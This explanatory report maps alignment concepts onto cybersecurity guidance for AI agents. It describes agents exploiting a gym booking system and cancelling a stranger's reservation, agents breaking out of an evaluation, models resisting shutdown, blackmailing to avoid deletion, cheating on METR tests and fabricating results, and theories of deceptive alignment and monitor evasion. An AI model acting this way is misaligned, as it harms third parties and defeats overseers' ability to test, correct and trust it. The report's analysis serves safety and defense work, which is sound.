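# How AI alignment concepts are restated in cybersecurity guidance

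## The alignment terms and the security terms

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Cybersecurity is the older practice of protecting information and computer systems from misuse, tampering and disruption. The two fields developed separate vocabularies and had little reason to compare them until AI agents appeared. An agent is a language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) connected to other software so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in. An agent with an email account and permission to edit files needs securing like any other user of a company's network. It can also do damage without being attacked, by pursuing the wrong goal, a problem alignment researchers described well before such agents existed. Security agencies now describe this problem too,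 sometimes in the researchers' terms and sometimes in their own, so a reader who knows only one vocabulary can easily miss what a passage refers to.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), dated 1 May, is joint guidance from six national agencies that advise on the defense of computer systems. The directorate's partners were the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom, and the US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) noted that organizations increasingly build agents into mission-critical environments. NCSC-NZ's summary, *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, gives the scope as threats to agents, vulnerabilities within them, and risks that arise from the agents' own behavior,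 which is the part that concerns alignment.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's standards agency. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models and works with industry on AI security. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of the main security risks in software, including software built on language models.

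Guidance from all these bodies on AI agents is voluntary, so its writers can use a word like "rogue" without anyone having to settle exactly what it covers. By contrast, the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* describes a "binding operational directive" as a compulsory direction to a federal agency, and some NIST standards also bind federal agencies.

### The alignment terms

A misaligned objective is any goal a model in effect pursues that differs from what its developer or user intended, whatever caused the difference. Alignment researchers care a good deal about the cause, and most of their narrower terms indicate it.

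Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had collected around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming*. One comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face was on top, which was easier than picking the block up and placing it on the blue one. When the objective is a training reward or score, as here, researchers also call the behavior reward hacking.

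Krakovna and colleagues blame the way the designers specified the task, not the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. A better algorithm can make matters worse, since it will find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Learning the reward from human judgments doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their cases, a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. They also saw the connection with security early. They suggested that the designer of a traffic-routing agent might unknowingly assume that the routing software has no security vulnerabilities, and that a clever enough agent could find one and use it.

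The term is still in use. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, applies it to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and attacked another company's systems looking for the answers.

Goal misgeneralization looks similar but is a different failure. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training objective was correct. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers moved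 the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting coins, but in every training level going right also led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt at a fix, shows roughly how little the coin had mattered. An agent with the standard training got it in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

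The formal definition of goal misgeneralization excludes failures of capability. Goal misgeneralization occurs if an agent scores low on its training reward R in a changed environment while it still acts capably and appears to optimize some other reward R′, which Langosco and colleagues call its behavioral objective. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two probabilities for the path τ that the agent follows. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if it came from a system pursuing some reward, averaged over the possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if it came from an arbitrary policy with no goal. If p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average, and R is still low, the agent is competently doing the wrong thing. An agent that gets stuck or wanders at random has had a failure of capability. This is a lesser worry because, although incompetence causes accidents,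 a capable agent with the wrong goal can use all its skill to reach a very bad state.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the concept to any learning system and added the condition that the system must also be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. In one case, they gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, where it had to ask the user for each value before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" It had learned the goal of asking the user at least one question before answering. Their definition does not require the model to have an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one, only that its behavior fits the wrong goal and does not fit the right one.

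These experiments are small and old, and the distinction they illustrate is less clean than the definitions suggest. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. By that standard, the designers who always put the coin on the right misspecified the task, and CoinRun could be considered a specification problem too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together, since developers may reward the wrong thing and the system may then generalize badly even from that. The distinction is still useful in clear cases, where one can check whether what the system did satisfied the reward or instruction as written. Flipping the block earned a reward in the Lego task, but running past the coin earned none in CoinRun.

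Deceptive alignment began as pure theory. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if training produced a model that searches for ways to achieve an objective different from the one used in training. They called the problem of making these two objectives match inner alignment, and the problem of making the training objective match the programmers' intentions outer alignment. If the model also understands that training will modify it whenever it scores badly, it has a reason to score well for the time being. They described this deceptive alignment as a "hypothetical phenomenon" and illustrated it with a robot on a three-by-three grid.

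Suppose training rewards a robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and its designers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it heads for B straight away, the designers correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, they leave it unchanged, and it can go to B in the remaining three runs. The second strategy reaches B more often, so the robot behaves well exactly as long as doing so keeps its objective intact. The argument needs some strong assumptions. The model's objective must extend past the next modification, and the model must have some grasp of what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether these conditions are possible and whether they are likely as separate questions.

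The broader term, strategic deception, covers any case in which a system gives false information or hides its abilities or aims in a way that serves its objective. It does not depend on this particular account of training.

### The security terms

The NIST practice guide *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) presents what security protects as the "CIA triad" of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. Availability means that people who need information or a system can get to it in time. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction, though some documents on AI stretch the word to cover a model's behavior. The U.S. Code defines all three in nearly the same words and uses them to define an "incident" as an event that endangers one of the three without lawful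 authority, or that violates a law, security policy or acceptable use policy.

The other basic terms describe how such an event comes about, and an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrates them. A company uses an agent to monitor incoming email. An attacker sends a phishing message containing instructions for the agent, which follows them and downloads malware. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a model's input, directly or through something the model reads, to redirect the model. NIST's online glossary, in the most common wording of its *threat* entry, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organization through unauthorized access, the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. The attacker's message clearly fits this definition. A vulnerability is a weakness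 that a threat can exploit, which here is the agent's failure to tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's.

NIST's *security control* entry describes a control as a safeguard that protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. One control in this case would be to let the agent read mail but not install software. This would apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. NIST's *least privilege* entry extends the rule to "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that describes AI agents fairly well, although it dates from 2015 or earlier.

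Security terms, like alignment terms, can apply without an attacker. The meanings under NIST's *threat source* entry include situations that accidentally trigger a vulnerability, and one version lists natural disaster, technical failure and human error. NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers weaknesses that a threat source could exploit "or trigger", and one of its variants includes any software flaw that causes unintended behavior. Cawthra and colleagues include "honest mistakes" among the dangers to data. The vocabulary can therefore cover an uncompromised model (one that no attacker has poisoned, backdoored or hijacked) that does harm because its objective is wrong.

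The two sets of terms fit awkwardly, though, on the question of authorization. Cawthra and colleagues define data integrity as the property that nobody has altered data without authorization, while the statute refers to "improper" modification. If an agent with permission to edit customer records edits them wrongly in pursuit of a misaligned objective, the edit is surely improper. Whether it is also unauthorized depends on whether authorization means the permission set in the system or the intention of the person who granted it. Security practice tends to use the permission, because it has to enforce its rules in software.

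### Naming by cause and naming by effect

A case from August 2026 shows both sets of terms applied to one event. ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the incident to specification gaming: the agent achieved what the user had asked for in a way the user had not approved.

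A security analyst could describe the same event without that term. The harm was to integrity, because the agent changed the waiting list improperly. The vulnerability was presumably a booking system that let one customer's software remove another customer. The control would be a check on the gym's server, or a rule that the agent must ask before changing anyone else's booking. This analysis is useful, but it would be equally true if the user had told the agent to remove the other customer from the list, or if an attacker had planted the instruction by prompt injection.

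The main difference in form between the vocabularies is that alignment terms usually describe how a behavior arose, while security terms usually identify what was harmed, what weakness allowed it and which control applies. There are exceptions, such as prompt injection, a security term that names a cause.

Each set of terms suits the people who use it. A company that runs an agent it bought from someone else can see the record the agent altered and the permission that allowed the change, and it can withdraw that permission right away. It usually cannot see how the developer trained the model. This may not matter much for specification gaming, since comparing the user's request with the result often reveals the problem. Goal misgeneralization is harder to establish from outside because the diagnosis depends on knowing that the training objective was correct. Deceptive alignment is harder still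 because the behavior is meant to look right.

The developer's fix depends on what caused the failure. If the reward was wrong, as with the Lego block, the developer has to rewrite it. In CoinRun the reward was fine, so rewriting it would not have helped, but adding a few more varied levels did. Making the system more capable could make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will do and one that scores the results. Better predictions ordinarily mean fewer mistakes, but if the scoring is biased, they let the system plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

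Deceptive alignment would also undermine the CoinRun remedy of more varied training. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that enough training in varied environments would force a model to represent the training objective fully, but that the model could do so without adopting that objective. More varied training might then only teach the model more about how to appear aligned.

Least privilege works against all of these at once, since an agent that cannot delete a record will not delete it for any reason. This is an advantage of naming failures by their effects, and it probably explains much of the appeal of security language for agents. But least privilege does not change the agent's objective. A reader who knows a failure only as "unexpected behavior" can still restrict the agent's permissions, but cannot tell whether the developer should rewrite the objective or vary the training,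 or how far to trust the next test the agent passes.

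## How to test whether a concept has survived restatement

Familiar terms are weak evidence that a concept has survived restatement, because a document can use a term without its original meaning or describe most of the concept without naming it. The five questions below are for checking what a passage covers. This procedure was developed for this report, and no agency or standards body has adopted it.

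1. Does the definition require an attacker?
2. Whose intention is the standard: the developer's, the operator's (the organization running the agent), the user's, or a written policy's?
3. Does it separate a system that fails at its task from one that succeeds at the wrong task?
4. Does it allow for a system that behaves differently when someone is testing or watching it?
5. Which control comes attached, and who is supposed to apply it?

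If the risk in a passage requires an attacker, the passage does not describe an uncompromised model with a misaligned objective, whatever terms it uses. Headings do not reliably show the difference. Under "Behaviour risks", the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. This attack does not depend on the agent having a wrong goal. The paragraph just below it, on goal misalignment, involves no attacker.

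The insider also got exactly what he asked for. The agent behaved well by the standard of the user's intention and went wrong only by the standard of the organization running it. Documents switch between these standards without marking the change. The May guidance refers to what developers did not anticipate and to the intention behind the goal, while the Australian Signals Directorate's August notice on the gym booking restates the same idea in terms of the user's intention. The 2026 paper *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* mainly uses the user's request as its standard. The paper counts an agent as misaligned if the agent picks the wrong tool (for instance, proposing to send money when the user wanted to request $30), fills in the wrong details, or acts on its own interpretation of a vague request without asking. A check built on that standard would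 presumably allow the insider's deletion.

A phrase like "unexpected behavior" can obscure the difference between failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one. Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. Langosco and colleagues tried their formal test on a similar pair of failures in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.0674 for the path of an agent that got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments,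 so the test is impractical for a system like a company's email assistant.

Asking a language model to rate harm can sometimes show whether it fails to recognize the harm or recognizes it but acts anyway. *ManagerBench* (2025) had models compare the harm done by two options on a seven-point scale, where a score near 1 meant that the option serving the operational goal was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. People averaged 2.14, and the eight models or model settings averaged between 1.07 and 2.99. Many of the models still chose the harmful option when they had a goal to meet. Because they already recognized the harm, teaching them to recognize it better would not have fixed the problem.

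Behavior under observation matters because many controls rely on tests. A passage that assumes an agent will act in use as it did in the test has dropped both strategic deception and evaluation awareness. The May guidance avoids this assumption by warning that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation, and it recommends varying the evaluation's timing. The change can also make a model look worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post by researchers who investigate why models misbehave, cites Gemini models that recognized a test for a particular bad action and took the action on purpose.

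Finally, the control attached to a concept shows where the writers located the fault, but it may be meant for someone other than the reader. The May guidance begins each group of recommendations with a line naming its audience. It advises developers and vendors to detect specification gaming with adversarial testing and reward modeling (training a separate model to score behavior). It advises vendors and operators to set clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules and to limit privileges. A company that bought its agent can use the developers' recommendations when choosing a product, but it cannot carry out most of them itself.

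### One action with four possible causes

The May guidance's example of a wrong goal is an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, the share of time it is running. The agent disables security updates because installing them means rebooting. The agencies call this specification gaming. The passage does well on most of the questions because the failure needs no attacker, the standard is the intention behind the goal, and the agent succeeds at something nobody wanted. But the agencies discuss testing only under the next heading, and they assign the control that names specification gaming to developers and vendors.

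But the same action could have other causes. For example, the agent might have read a web page where an attacker had planted an instruction to turn updates off. This would be prompt injection, and the agent's own objective may be fine.

Now suppose there was no attacker and the operator wrote "keep the server up this week", meaning that it should not crash. The agent misread this ambiguous request as ruling out planned reboots too, and did not ask what the operator meant.

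In specification gaming, the objective is clear but wrong. The vendor rewarded the agent in training for server uptime, and the operator also set uptime as its target. The agent can increase uptime by disabling updates.

In the goal misgeneralization case, the vendor's reward was correct because the agent earned it only for servers that were both running and up to date. But in the training environment, no update required a reboot and every reboot was a crash, so an agent that had learned only to avoid reboots would have earned the full reward. On the operator's servers, updates do require reboots, and the agent turns updates off even though it can install them. If the vendor scored this episode with the training reward, this agent would do badly, whereas the agent that gamed its specification would do well.

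The table gives a judgment on whether each of four remedies would deal with each cause.

| Cause | Input filtering | Clearer objective | Removing the permission | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Partly | Partly | Blocks this action | Partly |
| Ambiguous request | No | Yes | Blocks this action | Partly |
| Specification gaming | No | Partly | Blocks this action | Only with a corrected reward |
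| Goal misgeneralization | No | Unreliably | Blocks this action | Only with more varied situations |

Input filtering scans what the agent reads for suspicious instructions. It can catch the attacker's web page, but it may miss an instruction worded as ordinary maintenance advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners claim only that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. Under the other three causes, the filter has no malicious text to catch, because the only instruction came from the operator. The agencies also list a check that the system has understood the intent before it acts. That would help with the ambiguous request, but it is a confirmation step that a filter for malicious text would not provide.

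A clearer objective might read, "Install security updates within seven days; planned reboots do not count as downtime." This resolves the ambiguity in the request. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers some experimental support for this approach. It examines models that interfered with their own shutdown to finish a set of math problems. The interference disappeared when the researchers stated plainly that the shutdown instruction took priority. Palisade Research, which had first reported the behavior, tried its own clearer prompts and did not eliminate it completely, so the wording evidently matters a good deal.

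The new wording closes one loophole for specification gaming, but the agent still has a target number to raise and may find another way to raise it. An explicit rule gives the agent grounds for refusing an instruction injected through the web page, but the attacker can also tell the agent to ignore the rule. A plain order may or may not prevent goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues note that Gopher's prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the variables, but it still asked "What's 6?"

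The retraining column is the most complicated. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions it finds in web pages. This reduces prompt injection but doesn't eliminate it, and it can cause problems elsewhere. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted false, defamatory material about its developer, Anthropic, in the real ones. This looked like deception, but Anthropic traced it to training against prompt injection, because the model mistook the planted material for an attack. For the ambiguous request, training could teach the agent to ask before acting, but the operator would still have to answer.

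To fix specification gaming, the vendor has to correct the reward by adding security to it, as with the Lego block. Fixing goal misgeneralization requires varying the training situations, as with CoinRun. Shah and colleagues found something similar with an agent that collected apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields earned nothing. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The uptime agent would similarly need training on updates that require reboots.

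It is hard to say in advance how much variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they scattered the cheese over an area around the corner, the agent still used location as a guide until that area was quite large.

Removing the permission applies least privilege, so its entry is the same in every row. If the server blocks the agent's account from changing the update settings, the updates stay on no matter why the agent tried to turn them off.

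This blocks only one action. An agent that still treats every reboot as a failure can postpone the maintenance window week after week, or keep the server too busy for the updater to run. It might also hide the alert that a reboot is due. The operator cannot remove every permission that allows this, because the agent needs some control over the servers to keep them running, and it can do harm even with the minimum permissions. The attacker can also plant a different instruction next time.

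### Acting without knowing the cause

Suppose that a week later the operator finds a log entry showing that the agent's account switched off automatic updates at 2:14 a.m. The entry would be the same under all four causes. A log of everything the agent read would help with some of them. It may contain the attacker's instruction. It will also contain the operator's vague request, but that doesn't prove the vagueness was to blame, since an agent with a bad goal also receives vague requests. The operator can't tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralization using their own logs, because that requires knowing the vendor's training reward.

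The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that the architecture of these systems can obscure what caused an action. Logs grow long and repetitive, tools may operate outside what the system monitors, and an agent may respond differently to prompts that look identical. The August notice on the gym booking illustrates the difficulty. Besides specification gaming, it lists over-optimization, ambiguous instructions, weakly enforced boundaries and exploitable software as factors that can make unsafe actions more likely. The directorate did not try to say how much each factor had contributed, and it could hardly have done so from a news report.

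Even researchers with much better access have trouble identifying what causes a model's behavior. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that the true causes are "usually unknown". The researchers test a suspected cause by editing the prompt, sampling 30 new responses and counting how often the behavior recurs. One model misdescribed the range of a function that returned random numbers, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it made the mistake. The full paper of the same name counts a claimed effect as true only if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The automated investigator had considered even the false claims promising enough to test. Tools that read the model's internal activity did not help predict which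 edits would matter, and an AI system that read only the transcript did just as well. Most of these behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, which gives little reason to expect better results in harder cases.

A model's behavior can also depend largely on a line in its prompt that nobody reading a log would pick out. In one experiment cited in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Claude Opus 4.1 responded in 86% of runs by blackmailing people who threatened to delete it. Its prompt included an instruction to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

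Even the people who trained a model may not know whether a failure came from goal misgeneralization or from a faulty reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps it was trained mostly on harmless questions and learned to be informative even when the answer could do harm, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the reward was at fault. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear.

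The best reason for naming failures by their effects is that an operator can respond before knowing the cause. An operator who finds the updates switched off has to turn them back on and remove the permission that day, and both steps are right under all four causes. Waiting for a diagnosis would leave the server exposed. A confident wrong diagnosis might be worse, because someone who blames an attacker and buys a better filter has not fixed a bad target.

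Whether the first repair will last still depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer will need something stronger and more expensive. A permission enforced by the server is harder to get around than a text filter, but the uptime agent could similarly use its remaining permissions to work around it.

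Finding the cause takes experiments. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on the problem, recommends reading the model's written reasoning for hypotheses and then changing the environment to test them. It relies on agreement among independent experiments because nobody has the true answer to check against. For the uptime agent, an investigator could rerun the episode without the suspect web page, then with the clearer instruction, then with updates that need no reboot. This is possible only if the operator kept the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and the rerun may still differ if the agent was using live outside services. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for tracing an incident to its root causes across the whole system. It could well show that nobody had required approval for a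 change to the update settings. The operator would still have to ask the vendor what the agent was rewarded for.

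## Specification gaming: a term the agencies have kept

The joint agency guidance of 1 May 2026 uses the term "specification gaming" itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it mainly covers agents built on language models, from their design to their daily operation. The agencies' general advice is that organizations should give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and consider whether they could drop a repetitive process instead of automating it.

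The guidance sorts risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow and inherits the agent's power to approve payments. Design and configuration risks come from how an organization sets the system up, for instance by checking an agent's permissions only once, at startup. Behavior risks, which include specification gaming, concern what the agent itself does. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which let a small error spread. Accountability risks come from the difficulty of tracing what caused an outcome.

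The agencies want organizations to handle all of this within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. They argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", which run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and so face many of the same threats as other IT. That is a good argument about stolen credentials but a weaker one about specification gaming, because an ordinary backup program doesn't look for another way to reach its target when something blocks it. The agencies partly concede this when they warn that governance designed for people does not always apply to agents.

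The agencies' description of an agent also suggests where specification gaming starts. They list "measurable goals identified from user directions" among an agent's key attributes, and their example is minimizing a server's downtime. They later describe an agent with nearly the same goal that disables security updates. The user wants a reliable server, but the agent works toward a number that stands in for reliability. Specification gaming is therefore possible in any agent that fits the description, including one that works as designed.

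### Three failures under one heading

Specification gaming appears in a passage of two short paragraphs headed "Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". The first paragraph is about agents that pursue objectives in ways their developers did not anticipate. It uses the term for shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve a goal but go against its intention "or create security vulnerabilities". The second paragraph adds over-optimization, in which an agent takes extreme or unsafe actions because nobody has clearly enforced its boundaries, and misread intent, in which an ambiguous task leads the agent to do something nobody expected.

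This is close to the researchers' meaning but a little wider. Because of the word "or", it also covers a shortcut that opens a security hole even if the user got exactly what they wanted. The opening line about what developers did not anticipate is wider still, since unanticipated behavior is not necessarily a fault. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) lists agents that hacked and deceived, but it also reports that Anthropic's Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old math problem after 650 failed ideas, presumably by a method nobody anticipated either.

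A made-up example shows how the three failures differ. A manager tells an agent to cut the average time that customers wait for a first reply. If the agent instantly sends everyone an empty acknowledgment, because that counts as a reply, it is gaming the specification. If it sends real answers but spends less and less time researching them, until many are wrong, that is over-optimization, because some hurrying was fine but the agent went too far. If the manager meant only the complaints queue and the agent rushed every queue, it misread the request.

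Each of these problems has a different fix. For the empty acknowledgments, the manager would redefine "reply". For the rushed answers, the manager would set a stopping point, such as a target of one hour with no credit for beating it. The agent could have avoided misreading the request by asking which queue the manager meant. The categories overlap, since over-optimization also depends on a flaw in the measure. If a measure matched its purpose perfectly, it would be safe to push to any extreme.

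Because all three share a heading, readers can easily mistake them for problems of unclear instructions. That reading is the most convenient for vendors, since it puts the fault in the customer's wording. An agent that games its objective may understand well what the customer wanted, and asking it to confirm the request would then achieve little.

The agencies do not use the term consistently outside this passage. When CISA announced the guidance, it warned of "emergent behaviors", which is closer to the document's heading on abilities that nobody programmed. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* did highlight specification gaming. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the OpenAI agents' escape from their evaluation by calling for "strong model alignment". It did not mention specification gaming, although CSIRO counts the escape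 as an example. Less than three weeks later, the directorate applied the term to another case that fits it no better.

### The gym booking

That later case was the Australian gym booking, which ABC News reported on 10 August. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* identifies the user as Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model, in this case Claude, carry out tasks on its own. He asked the agent for a place in a popular morning class, and it booked months further ahead than the gym allowed. The website displayed the limit, but the software underneath did not enforce it.

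Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class. The agent found that the software did not check who was canceling a reservation. According to the messages in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent "tested" this on the person in first place, the cancellation went through, and Andrew moved up to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. He then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

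Accounts of the ABC's report differ on what Andrew asked. Axios reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that he asked it to see whether there was a way to do so, and IBTimes UK also reports a question. If he gave an order, the agent carried it out through a loophole, which is specification gaming as the agencies define it. If he asked a question, the agent only had to answer, but it treated the question as permission. The agent's own word, "tested", fits the question somewhat better.

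In its notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) named specification gaming and listed ambiguous instructions among the other possible factors. Even if Andrew gave an order, his case differs from the Lego block example. The researchers didn't get the stack of blocks they wanted, but Andrew did move up the list as he wanted. The agent disregarded a stranger's place, the gym's rules and, probably, Andrew's unstated wish not to harm anyone. The directorate can call this a conflict with the user's intention only if that intention includes avoiding everything he would have objected to. That is a reasonable way to read a request, but it means that almost any harmful side effect of a successful task would count as specification gaming.

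Other security writers called the incident an attack. AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026), from an Australian cybersecurity organization, described what is believed to be the country's first known "autonomous AI-powered cyber attack". But an attack normally has an attacker, and it is hard to say who that was in this case. IBTimes UK points out that the three relevant offences in Australian law all require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorized, and Andrew had only wanted a gym class. The directorate's term fits better because it does not require anyone to have meant harm.

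### How often models do this

One gym booking is weak evidence of how common the behavior is. Better evidence comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

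METR considers a model to be cheating if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

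METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how it counted the runs with cheating. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

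OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. The finding is unflattering to OpenAI, which acknowledges in its own system card, as quoted by R&D World, "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

METR's "cheating" differs slightly from specification gaming. A model that exploits a bug gets the score without doing the task, much as the robot arm did. A model that uses a forbidden strategy also games the score, but it disobeys the task's instructions to do so.

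The behavior has continued in later models. In autumn 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released CheatBench, a benchmark of how often models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating probabilities of 78% for Grok and 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. These rates come from different tasks than METR's, so they can't show whether cheating has risen or fallen since June. METR also warned that a sharp drop in visible misbehavior could make it more worried, because models might have learned to avoid detection.

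In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder for METR to measure. METR's update includes more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Using a human judge leaves a model no automatic checker to exploit, although the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera did fool a human judge.

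### Better rewards and lists of prohibitions

When developers use reward modeling and adversarial testing against specification gaming, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want them to include security constraints alongside performance goals. These constraints correct the objective itself, but developers have to know which ones to add. A reward model is also a specification, so an agent can learn to satisfy it without doing what developers wanted.

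Adversarial testing should find some of these loopholes before customers do, but it will probably miss others. METR had already used its tasks on several models, and Sol still found ways around them. Training a model on what the tests find is also risky. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that reinforcement learning may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors if that is the most efficient way to earn the reward.

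The agencies advise companies that deploy agents to back the "do-not-do" rules with hard constraints such as deny lists. A deny list in the surrounding software blocks an action even if the agent ignores its instructions, but only if someone has thought to put the action on the list.

Writing about the gym case, Engadget asks whether Andrew was supposed to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". An instruction about the waiting list would have worked, but nobody would think to include it before reading the story. A ban on hacking is general enough to write in advance, but the agent then has to decide what counts as hacking. It might not have counted the cancellation, because the booking software accepted it like any other request.

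Poor foresight is only part of the problem with listing prohibited actions. Such a list closes the gap between an objective and its purpose only if it covers every action that meets the objective but defeats the purpose. To know that the list was complete, the operator would need a description of everything that defeats the purpose. An operator who had that description could have put it in the objective, leaving the agent no gap to exploit. An agent can also obey a prohibition literally and still defeat its purpose. For example, an agent that may not cancel a stranger's reservation might move it to another day.

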